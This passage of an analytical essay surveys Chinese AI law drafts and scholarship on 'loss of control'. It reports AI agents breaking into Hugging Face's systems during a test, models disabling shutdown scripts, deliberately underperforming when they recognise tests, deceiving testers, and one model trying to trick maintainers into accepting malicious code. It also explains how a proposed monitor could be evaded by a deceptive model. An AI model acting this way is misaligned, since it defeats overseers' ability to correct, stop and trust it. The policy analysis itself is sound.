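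Liu then argued more broadly against legislating for strong AI, by which she meant systems with wills of their own and more intelligence than people. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive, she reasoned, so a law written for them might sit unused for decades. She compared it to writing rules for aliens or Iron Man. She thought the attempt would also fail because a more intelligent species would have no reason to accept rules that people had written for it earlier, and by then might be thinking about how to legislate for humans.

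This argument is persuasive only if the law is supposed to bind the machines. Most safety researchers who want regulation would impose duties on the companies that build AI, and companies can obey a law today. Liu came close to this point when she wrote that technical rules for AI need only address the people who develop and use it. If she is right that nobody could impose rules on a superintelligent system once it exists, her paradox is a reason to legislate early, while people can still set the conditions for building one.

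The argument that AI risk is distant has also weakened. Liu wrote three years before ChatGPT, when she could describe AI in Chinese courts as little more than a faster way to take notes and find documents. Legislators in 2026 have to deal with AI agents that have already broken into another company's computers.

### Can trust be the purpose of the law?

Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at CASS, thinks the debate is stuck because everyone is trying to divide a fixed amount of weight among efficiency, safety and innovation. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang proposes making trust the main purpose of AI legislation. Patients who trust a hospital's AI will let it use their data, which helps developers improve it. A company that trusts regulators to keep the rules stable will invest in research. Safety, efficiency and innovation can then support one another.

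Wang thinks people need to know why a system made a decision about them, whom to complain to, and who will pay if it was wrong, but does not expect them to understand how the technology works. Wang would therefore require developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or sentencing, to register their algorithms and submit them to a substantive official review. Developers of ordinary systems would register theirs after release. Regulators would also measure trust through questionnaires, complaints and outside assessments, and supervise trusted companies more lightly.

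This could work well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Customers notice when the bank refuses them without a reason, and they can report it. But people are less likely to notice that a popular chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, or that it behaves well only when it detects a test. A questionnaire might show that people trust such a chatbot completely, and regulators would then relax their supervision of a company that needs closer supervision.

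Wang defines safety as a condition in which people can control risks and repair losses. This is sensible for most harms that courts see, but it leaves out extinction, since nobody could repair that loss. Wang also argues that small technical flaws will not cause a systemic safety crisis if users trust the product, the company and the regulator. This may be true of a panic, but a cyberattack on a power grid can succeed whether or not people trust the grid's operator.

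### One general law, or sector rules first?

Wang wants a single AI law, because separate laws for each field can overlap, contradict one another and define the same words differently. Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, prefer to start with narrower rules. They argue that industries differ too much for one general law to regulate them precisely (*AI governance calls for effective legislation*, China Daily, 2026, excerpts from their July interview with Legal Daily). They think China should first learn from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes, and pass a comprehensive law once the conditions are right.

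Zhi and Dai propose that over the next three to five years China make it easier to trade data and computing power, strengthen rules on algorithm registration and security assessments, settle who is liable for what, and connect its laws with international rules. They also want clear safety red lines, but the published excerpts do not specify where they would draw them.

A sector approach suits driverless cars because transport officials already know about brakes and road accidents. It suits general-purpose models less well because the uses of a single model, such as writing poems, advising patients and searching for weaknesses in software, don't all fall under one ministry. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology raises this difficulty, citing a British government paper, in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024). The book is a collection of short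 essays, mostly by people who worked on the two drafts.

Other scholars also want to avoid heavy rules. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, call for a definite minimum level of safety but warn that treating everything as a security problem would harm innovation. Ling and Ma (2025), of Peking University's law school, compare the European Union's regulators to a strict parent, those of the United States to a night watchman, and those of China and Britain to partners of the companies they regulate, in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*.

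Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's recent AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but regulators can fall behind the technology, and risks can then grow until they cause accidents or even disasters.

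Her objection is more serious for AI than for most industries. Chinese officials left internet platforms largely alone for years before fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market power. A late fine can still restore some competition, but it could not recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Experts may also misjudge how much time they have. In May 2024 Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University wrote that the risks of generative AI were becoming stable and familiar, and that the effects of powerful new products had not gone far beyond what legislators imagined. Just over two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zhi and Dai's plan covers three to five years, and AI may change more than once in that time.

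### What the two drafts do about extreme risk

The CASS team and Zhang Linghan's university-based group have gone further and written full drafts of a general AI law. Most articles in these drafts cover ordinary matters such as data, copyright and fair treatment of users. The table compares the provisions most relevant to a catastrophe or to AI that escapes human control. The first column of rules comes from DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation of the CASS team's first version. The second comes from Zhang and Yang's draft, which appeared in March 2024.

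| | CASS model law 1.0 | University draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can continuously supervise and control AI (Art. 4) and take over listed systems at any time (Art. 50) | Developers set up human supervision and audits (Art. 9) and may interrupt critical AI in an emergency (Art. 56) |
| Official permission | Permit needed before developing or offering AI on a negative list (Arts. 23–24) | Licence needed only where other rules demand one (Art. 49); providers register critical AI (Art. 53) |
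| Foundation models | Risk management and a mostly external supervisory body (Art. 43) | Yearly risk assessment for models above a certain size and scale of use (Arts. 50 and 54) |
| General AI | No separate article | Value alignment, regular safety assessments and reports to regulators (Art. 77) |
| Exemptions | None for research or open-source AI | Scientific research and free, open-source AI (Art. 95) |

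#### The negative list

A negative list names the activities that need official permission. Under Article 24 of the CASS draft, a company must get a permit before developing a listed system, so the state can intervene before the system exists. To qualify, the company needs experts in human supervision, an emergency plan and technical measures that keep the AI controllable (Article 25). The company's head must also be a Chinese citizen, which has more to do with national security than with preventing accidents.

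The regulator normally has 45 days to decide once an application is complete. It can suspend a permit after a major incident, and the company must apply again if the risks change (Articles 27 to 29). Most Western safety researchers have not persuaded their own governments to adopt regulatory powers this strong.

How much protection it offers would depend on what officials put on the list. The draft leaves this to the regulator, which would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73). The regulator would have to consider how important the AI is to the economy and how much harm it could do "if attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized" (Article 23). These dangers all come from outside the system, and they don't include a model learning the wrong goal in training.

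The second version, from April 2024, had contributors from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Zhou Hui, who leads the team, explains that this version still requires permits for listed activities but reduces everyone else's duties. Providers outside the list would file details with the regulator only if they had enough users, and companies that only did research and development would not have to file. Zhou wanted to spare businesses the cost and uncertainty of vague risk categories.

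The number of users is a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty product could hurt, but it says little about the risk of losing control of an AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test and had no customers. Under the second version, officials would overlook such a system unless the negative list included it. The team has since published a third version, so its views on these points may not be final.

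#### Foundation models and open source

Foundation models are large models that other developers adapt for many purposes. Article 43 of the first CASS version requires their developers to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their work. The developers must also publish a yearly social responsibility report and stop serving customers who seriously break the law. The outsiders could be useful if they had access to the models and the authority to stop a release, but the article doesn't explicitly give them either.

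Zhang and Yang place foundation models in a wider class of "critical AI" once they pass a certain level of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and use. The drafters don't specify the level. Zhang Linghan describes these models as having reached a certain level of capability, so size seems to serve as a proxy for capability. Size is a convenient measure because developers know it before training ends. But a small model can also be dangerous, for instance if somebody trains it specifically to design toxins.

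Anyone covered by the rules must assess critical AI at least once a year, disclose risks to users and keep an emergency plan. They may interrupt the system's operation when necessary, and must restart it promptly once the risk has passed (Article 56). The restart requirement is sensible for a hospital's computer system, but it would be hard to establish that the risk had passed if a model had tried to deceive its testers.

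Article 95 exempts free, open-source AI from the draft, which could remove many powerful models from these rules. Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, defends the exemption in Yang and colleagues' collection. He says that people who give a model away can't really control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. Safety researchers often argue that developers should test a model more carefully before releasing it because they lose control of it afterward. This disagreement matters in practice because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have given away some of their best models.

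The university draft also excludes military AI, because the Central Military Commission would regulate it separately. Han wants the research exemption to protect university laboratories, and says developers should lose it once their work leads to products for other people.

#### Value alignment

Article 77 of the university draft requires developers of general AI to make it safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". They must also assess its safety regularly, based on its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator. The first CASS version has no equivalent article. The university draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. Today's leading chatbots could fit that definition, so the article could apply before anyone builds a superintelligence.

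This is the closest that either text comes to the main concern of Western alignment researchers. It would be hard to enforce, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system has the right goals. Officials who enforced the article strictly might have to ban the most advanced models, but if they accepted a reasonable effort, a company could comply and still release a dangerous system. The drafters do not say what a model would have to do to pass.

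Their general rule on safety measures, Article 41, gives regulators some help by requiring measures to be appropriate to the size of the risk, its probability, the state of the technology and the cost. This is proportionality in a form an economist would recognise. The rule could justify expensive precautions or very few, depending on whether the regulator takes a 1% chance of extinction seriously.

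The scholars' drafts thus provide for more human control than an outsider might expect from a debate about jobs and liability. This does not settle what Chinese scholars mean by control, since a person who can switch off a machine may still be unable to correct it.

### Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests

Western safety researchers tend to favour rules based on what a model can do. A developer first names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, then tests for it during and after training. If the model has that ability, the developer must add safeguards, such as better protection against theft, or stop until it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published such a policy.

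In a dangerous-capability test, testers might ask one group of biology students to plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help and another group to do the same with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the model gives real assistance. Other tests check whether a model can break into a computer or copy itself to a new one.

Under the Chinese drafts, regulators would look mainly at where a system is used, how large it is and how many people use it. Sun is closer to the safety researchers here, because he wants the law to treat ability and understanding as basic categories, alongside the field of use. He also objects that a fixed label can't keep up with a changing system, which is one of the better arguments for repeated tests.

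Western governments have also used size to decide which models to regulate, so the contrast is less sharp than it may seem. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models above a higher threshold, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cheng cited both rules as evidence that foreign regulators concentrate on a few very powerful systems and leave most others alone, and wanted China to do something similar.

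Capability tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Companies that write their own thresholds can relax them when a rival catches up. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, Zhou Hui (2024) considers developers of foundation models essential for finding and reducing risks, but lists obstacles including a shortage of computing power for tests, the difficulty of assessing risks and the companies' preference for their own interests.

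Permits could solve part of this problem, because a company can't waive a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. Nothing in the CASS team's first draft would prevent officials from putting an ability on the negative list, for example by requiring a permit for any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. But somebody would have to test for the ability, and a developer that discovered it only after training had begun would have to stop and apply for a permit then.

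Most company policies lack an outside body with the right to examine the evidence and refuse permission, and lawyers could also add one. Without that supervision, a company can ignore a bad result from its own tests. The regulator would still need test results to know which models to stop.

### Where the official law stands

China's legislators are moving much more slowly than the scholars. In June 2023 the State Council planned to prepare a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2026 plan of the legislature's Standing Committee, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), still listed AI among projects that needed research and drafting, together with changes to the laws on tourism and blood donation. Legislators would review these projects "as circumstances allow". The 15 bills already under review and the 19 due for a first reading did not include one on AI.

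The plan became public on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). It refers to legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean a general law or something narrower. The State Council's own agenda for the year was more ambitious and included faster work on comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

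Officials have been cautious about what an AI law should contain. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times in March that AI legislation was a global problem and that China had to balance regulating the technology with protecting its development. In November Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution service, said prosecutors would help advance an AI law. He named opaque algorithms, poisoned data and AI hallucinations as new dangers, and also spoke about criminals who use deepfakes, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).

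On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but no AI law. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that it also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, so China joined an international AI body before it had a general AI law. The economic planning agency promised that month to speed up the drafting of the AI law. A first reading before 2027 still looks unlikely, although Party leaders can add a bill to the schedule if they want.

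This leaves scholars some time to influence the text. Sun's own university released its revised draft the day after the Standing Committee's session ended.

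## What does loss of control mean in Chinese scholarship?

The term shikong (失控), or "loss of control", appears in Chinese philosophy, law and technical guidance, and Xi Jinping has used it too. Writers apply it to very different things, from a robot that malfunctions to a superintelligence that competes with humanity. These differences would matter if a Chinese AI law required companies to keep AI under human control, because judges would have to decide when a company had lost control.

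### Li Qiang's definition

In December 2025, Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, tried to define "loss of control" for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). (He is neither China's premier nor the recruitment executive of the same name.) Li wrote that Chinese literature had "no established definition" of the term for AI. Chinese authors had discussed the danger for years, but they did not necessarily mean the same thing by it.

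Li starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is to be in charge of something and keep it within bounds. Loss of control is the opposite and has two dimensions. A system can stop working according to its rules or people's wishes, and people can lose the ability to manage it. Li considers an AI system out of control if either happens, meaning that it doesn't pursue the goals people intended or that people can't effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

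This definition is very wide because a system has to meet only one of the two conditions. A robotaxi that stops in a junction meets the first, even though its operator can send someone to drive it away. A trading program that makes money as its owner intended but that nobody can stop meets the second. Western safety researchers would worry about the trading program and usually call the robotaxi a malfunction. A Chinese count of "loss-of-control incidents" could therefore include thousands of ordinary faults.

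The first condition also covers misalignment, since a model that has learned to do whatever its grader scores highly is not pursuing the intended goal. Li quotes a 2025 white paper on AI agents that lists a mismatched objective as one cause of "behavioral loss of control", along with poor resource management and drift as a system evolves.

### Who controls an agent that nobody ordered to act?

Li then borrows two tests from international law. Courts developed them to decide whether a foreign state that supported an armed group was responsible for what the group did.

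Li suggests that lawyers could adapt the tests for whether a state controls an armed group by putting an AI system in the group's place. Under the "overall control" test, a state controls a group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as paying for, training or equipping it. The "effective control" test applies to particular acts and, in Li's summary, requires proof that the state directly ordered them. The International Court of Justice uses a somewhat wider version, in which a state can also be responsible because it controlled the operation during which the act took place.

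Suppose a company uses an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers. The company pays for the agent's computers, plans the agent's work every morning and reads its reports every evening. One night the agent breaks into a supplier's database to look up prices, although nobody told it to.

The company had overall control because it equipped the agent and planned its work. Paying the bills alone would not have been enough. It did not have effective control, because nobody ordered the break-in. The agent was therefore under control all night by the overall control test, but out of control by the effective control test as soon as it entered the database.

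Overall control is the better test for a court deciding who is liable. Companies use agents so that nobody has to order each step. Under the stricter test, which requires control over each step, a company could escape liability by keeping its instructions vague, and even a harmless email that the agent decided to send would count as a loss of control.

Neither test shows whether the company could have stopped the agent, which is what safety researchers most want to know. Suppose a manager orders the break-in and then changes her mind, but the agent has disabled its off switch. The company still passes both tests because it planned the agent's work and gave the order. Li's own definition handles this case better because it includes the ability to intervene.

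Similar problems arise between countries. Shao Pengming, who heads a technology security institute at Shenzhen Technology University, says in Guangming Daily's *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (2026) that when an AI system attacks a foreign network without orders, it is hard to tell an accident from sabotage. With a human hacker, investigators can often infer intent from the hacker's actions.

### An AI Chernobyl

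Weng Chunlu gives a more alarming account in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), which he wrote as a doctoral student at the Central Party School. He asks how to prevent an AI disaster comparable to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

Weng's review of earlier research shows that Chinese authors count many different problems as technology out of control. He discusses Nick Bostrom's theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, alongside Liu Yanhong's 2023 warning that foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT could spread hostile ideology and violate China's digital sovereignty. A Western safety researcher would treat these as unrelated problems. Weng also cites the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who warned in 2018 that a super AI could cause humanity to lose its leading place in the world.

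Weng writes that AI disasters can be "black swans", which nobody foresees, or "grey rhinos", which people see coming but ignore. He traces both to the same two causes, one of which is that people and AI understand the world differently. For example, a diagnostic system trained on millions of cases may treat a rare symptom as decisive without the doctor knowing why, and the doctor may then waver between following its advice and distrusting it.

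The other cause is that people can't easily reverse automated decisions. Like the first, it doesn't require a machine to have goals of its own. If a car detects a pedestrian, calculates a path and brakes within a tenth of a second, nobody has time to step in, and a small sensor error can become an accident. Errors can also spread between systems, as when trading programs react to each other and crash a market.

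In Weng's worst case, AI breaks free of human control and a society's values, technology and order collapse. Applying bottom-line thinking, he wants regulators to treat this scenario as certain to happen rather than as a small probability.

Taken literally, this would be a reason to stop building AI, which Weng does not want. It makes more sense as a rule for engineers. The designers of a nuclear plant include a containment structure as if the reactor will one day melt down, even if they think this very unlikely. The rule also avoids the argument over whether the yearly risk of extinction is 1% or 2%, a difference that can change Charles Jones's advice about stopping. But it doesn't help regulators decide how much to spend, because almost any measure looks worthwhile against a disaster that is assumed to be certain.

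Weng's safety measures include:

- a safety threshold for each system, beyond which people could no longer control its risks, and which developers adjust as the system and its surroundings change
- a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker
- monthly audits of models that can write code by themselves, and deposits for robots in proportion to the damage they could do
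- a worldwide freeze on certain functions of similar systems when any region detects an extreme risk
- lifelong liability for developers

A physical cut-off is a good safeguard for a system that runs in one building, but it would not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. The worldwide freeze could help with that if rival governments agreed to let one another switch off their AI. Lifelong liability might make developers more careful, but after the worst case there might be no court left to enforce it. Since all the leading models can now write code, the monthly audits would cover much of the industry.

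The "fourth-order" in Weng's title means that regulators should consider who created a risk and what its harm leads to later, as well as how the risk develops and what harm it does. Weng therefore includes AI's electricity use and the gradual loss of human work among its safety risks, and wants companies that replace workers with robots to pay for retraining. Weng's proposal is close to the economists', but Weng derives it from a theory of safety.

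He ends with an idea from the science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*. Some people in vital fields would live entirely apart from AI, so that no system could learn how they think, and humanity would keep a last weapon against AI.

### A new species and a contract

In *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism* (2026), Cheng Le and Gong Xuan of Zhejiang University's law school argue that increasingly capable and general models are becoming a new type of intelligent entity. They see this leading to a "species-level antagonism" between humanity and AI as groups, and argue that the catastrophic risks of AI may exceed what existing law can handle.

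Their proposals are much milder than this diagnosis. They propose a humanist approach in which countries cooperate on research, developers make models easier to explain and control, ethical rules put human welfare first, and the law adapts faster to changing values. They also want reliable forecasts of how the technology will develop, although they consider its unpredictability one of the main obstacles to governing it.

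Cheng and Gong do not explain in their abstract why a new type of intelligence would be an enemy. Being different is not enough, since dogs and people are different species and mostly get along. The Western argument about resources would supply a reason, because two capable agents with different goals may both want the same computers and electricity. Without such a reason, the antagonism is only a metaphor, and nobody can say whether a more explainable model would reduce it.

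A team led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University in Shanghai has written more fully about superintelligence. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report for the World AI Conference in July, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish everyday AI risks such as misinformation from cunzailun fengxian (存在论风险). This term is closer to "ontological risk" than to "existential risk", because it means a change in the way people exist, which may not kill anyone. The team define superintelligence as something with first-person experience and self-awareness that knows how to preserve itself.

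They borrow the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people live inside shared "spheres", from couples to nations, that shape who they are. In their account, AI forms a new sphere with its users, and "spherical risk" is the danger that develops inside it. Their example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father has sued Google. The team interprets the danger as more than a technical fault because it grew out of the relationship, which gradually changed how the man thought and felt.

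Such dependence can do serious harm, but a chatbot can cause it without being self-aware. The case also provides little evidence about what a superintelligence would do. It better fits Chin and colleagues' broad definition, under which people can lose control of their lives even if no AI system gains that control.

The Fudan team doubt that people could keep a superintelligence in a cage for long, so they propose a contract with it. A technical system would look for moral conflicts in four steps:

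1. A monitor compares how well the working model and a trusted reference model predict each piece of text, and adds up the differences.
2. If the total passes a set limit, the system interrupts its work and looks for a conflict between its rules.
3. If an action is both required and forbidden, the system labels it "both" and suspends it, so that it does not draw further conclusions from a contradiction.
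4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public makes the decision, which becomes a new rule for the system.

If the working model's prediction error is 0.2 units higher per word than the reference model's, and the limit on the total difference is 50 units, the system would stop after 250 words. A medical AI that had to choose between saving a patient and keeping a secret might trigger this alarm. A model with the wrong goal might not, because the monitor measures prediction error, and a deceptive model can predict text very well.

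The team would also create an "ethicist AI" to watch over the contract and call everyone together when it needs revision. A superintelligence would have one vote on revisions, the same as a person who chooses to live without AI enhancement. The team reasons that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence stronger than humanity would have no reason to obey.

But a system strong enough to ignore a command could also ignore a contract. Thomas Hobbes, whom the team discuss, thought people keep agreements only if some power can enforce them, and here the only such power would be the superintelligence itself. An equal vote is also hard to reconcile with the team's promise that humans will make the final decision.

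### How the official wording changed

Chinese officials wrote about loss of control before most of these scholars did. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies don't have to follow it, but it influences later standards. Under the internet regulator's direction, the committee drew up the latest version with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

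The table shows the wording in all three versions. The entries for the first two come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and those for the third from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | How AI escapes control | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | An explicit loss-of-control scenario |
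| 2.0 (September 2025) | The same could happen after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models may break rules, seize access, deceive testers and refuse instructions in order to finish a task | A warning about AI that improves itself |

In the third version, the committee describes things that have already happened, rather than future scenarios as in the first two. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. The committee also describes a break-in to a real outside system to raise a test score, which is very probably a reference to the attack on Hugging Face.

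The committee lists this behaviour among the technical flaws of models, next to hallucinations, and still mentions escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society. An engineer who uses the Framework as a checklist will therefore test for the problem as a defect, without having to decide whether machines can become self-aware.

In the preface to version 3.0, the committee says AI is showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed their ability to predict and control it. It also plans to work on shared norms for catastrophic risks, but in the same paragraph it calls innovation and development the top priority.

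In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that "we must" keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to limit AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging statements, but the speech is public. Xi was probably not responding to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in it only in late July.

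Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The committee copied this passage almost word for word into version 3.0. Scholars who want stricter rules can now quote China's leader in support.

It is less clear which kind of loss of control Xi wants to prevent. When version 2.0 came out, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control in that version. But in May 2026 the regulator and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities in guidelines for AI agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour,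 and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures sound more like product safety than protection from human extinction.

### Does AI have to be self-aware to escape control?

The early versions of the Framework and the Fudan report both link loss of control to self-awareness. Western safety researchers usually don't, because their argument needs only a capable system with the wrong goal. A chess program, for example, isn't self-aware, but it will still take an opponent's queen if that helps it win.

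The difference affects when regulators act. There is no agreed test for machine self-awareness, so regulators who treated it as the warning sign could wait indefinitely. They could also relax too soon if philosophers convinced them that machines will never be conscious.

Other Chinese experts blame poor management. Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has reproduced some of the recent incidents and found that certain leading models attacked real systems under specific test conditions. In *AI越界警示*, an article for Xinhua Daily Telegraph, Hu (2026) says such incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone self-aware. She thinks developers reward models too much for finishing tasks, put too few limits on how they do it, and rely on weak barriers, such as telling a model not to go online instead of disconnecting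 it from the network.

Hu recommends that developers give agents as little access as possible and let outsiders audit them. Hu also wants a person to confirm any action that involves money, important data or industrial equipment, and testers to examine a model again whenever it gets a major update, new tools or wider permissions.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI 122 times and saw unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, according to Guangming Daily. In the worst case, a model tried to trick a software project's maintainers into accepting malicious code. Hu's caution is reasonable, since more than nine runs in ten had no violation. But if the same rate applied to a million tasks, there would be violations in about 82,000 of them. The rate may well be lower for ordinary tasks, because they are not tests of hacking ability.

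Some Chinese writers now use the Western explanation. A week after Xi's speech, the website of the Party's journal Qiushi published a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), under the name Zhong Yan. Zhong describes Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole planet to do it. Such a system removes whatever is in its way, without malice. Zhong adds that even if everything an AI system says is safe, thousands of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined.

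Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that the risk is increasingly accepted as real. Shao Pengming describes the agents as breaking through limits because this helped them complete their tasks, which is an example of instrumental convergence, although Shao doesn't use the term.

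The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than the early Framework suggests, but they still differ on how much good management can achieve. If careless developers are the whole problem, a careful company can fix its permissions and keep building stronger models. But if training can't reliably give a model the right goals, those precautions may fail once the model is clever enough to get around them. Hu partly accepts the second view, because she wants alignment training to cover what models do as well as what they say.

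### Losing control of weapons knowledge

Chinese authors also use shikong for cases where AI does exactly what its user wants. In version 2.0 of the Framework, which Li quotes in his glossary entry, the committee describes a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI companies train their models on a wide range of texts, including some on basic weapons science. If a model can also look up documents while it answers, terrorists could use its help to design and make a weapon, and existing arms controls could fail.

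In this scenario, governments lose control of dangerous knowledge, but the model still follows instructions. Western researchers usually call this misuse and treat it separately from loss of control over the model, because the two problems need different solutions. A company can reduce misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data, checking who its customers are and teaching the model to refuse certain requests. These measures would not give the model better goals, and a model that follows every instruction could be more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable model.

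Chinese usage is not consistent either. In March 2026 the Tsinghua centre that published Li's definition released *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report on terrorists and criminals who exploit AI. It includes a chapter by Li, but the report's title uses lanyong (滥用), or "misuse". Diplomats should probably ask which meaning applies before they sign a joint statement against loss of control. Otherwise, one government might think it had agreed to keep instructions for making weapons out of chatbots, while the other thought it had agreed to limit superintelligence.

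### Preparing for AI as for an earthquake

China may be able to handle both dangers through its existing system for disasters. Since February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan has listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) argues from this that officials are taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, for example through a weapon built with AI's help or a system that escapes its creators.

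Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues want to fit Western-style frontier safety policies, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, into the first two phases. Developers would announce their tests, danger thresholds and safeguards in the first phase and repeat the tests at set intervals in the second. For instance, a company might promise to delay a release if its model could copy itself to another computer without help, and then check for this ability every few months during training.

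TC260 has already issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, with ten incident categories and four severity levels. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, have proposed "yellow lines" at which developers add protection and "red lines" at which they may have to stop development or release. In November 2025 CAICT tested fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a complete cyberattack program from the models.

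However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's present rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make safety policies compulsory for leading developers. This is a promising way for Western ideas to influence Chinese regulation, because officials wouldn't have to accept any theory of superintelligence. They could require a test for self-copying whether they blamed the danger on self-awareness, bad goals or careless management.

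Early warnings are easy to ignore, though. The Fudan team retells an ancient story about the physician Bian Que, who told a ruler three times that he was ill and would get worse without treatment. The ruler felt fine and did nothing. By the fourth visit the disease had reached his bone marrow, and Bian Que fled. A company whose model fails a safety test is in a similar position, since its customers are happy and nobody has been hurt.

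Disaster planners can also base flood warnings on decades of records, but developers have no such records for AI catastrophes and would have to guess the first thresholds. A permanent loss of control might leave no third or fourth phase in which to correct that guess.

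## How do sovereignty and rivalry with the United States shape Chinese views?

Chinese scholars who write about control over AI also ask which country controls it. For example, a Brazilian bank that relies on an American model could lose access overnight if the US government restricted exports, even if the model had always worked as intended.

Three claims about rivalry with the United States often appear together in Chinese writing:

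- Dependence on foreign chips and models is a risk in itself.
- Falling behind in AI is more dangerous than most of the harm AI might do.
- Talk of existential risk serves American companies and gives them discourse power, the ability to set the terms in which countries discuss AI.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, an official might want Chinese-made chips because American supplies are unreliable, and still think extinction is a real danger.

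### Dependence on foreign chips and models

Washington has restricted China's access to technology for nearly a decade. Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University, described the stages of these restrictions in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

Donald Trump's first administration mainly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. Joe Biden's administration restricted the advanced chips and manufacturing equipment that China needs to build powerful AI, and in 2024 extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

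Chinese lawyers have responded by looking to legislation to address supply problems. In Yang and colleagues' 2024 collection, Cheng Ying lists a shortage of original theory, fragile supply chains and continuing American pressure among China's longer-term problems. Cheng wants an AI law to address them with public money, tax breaks and government purchasing.

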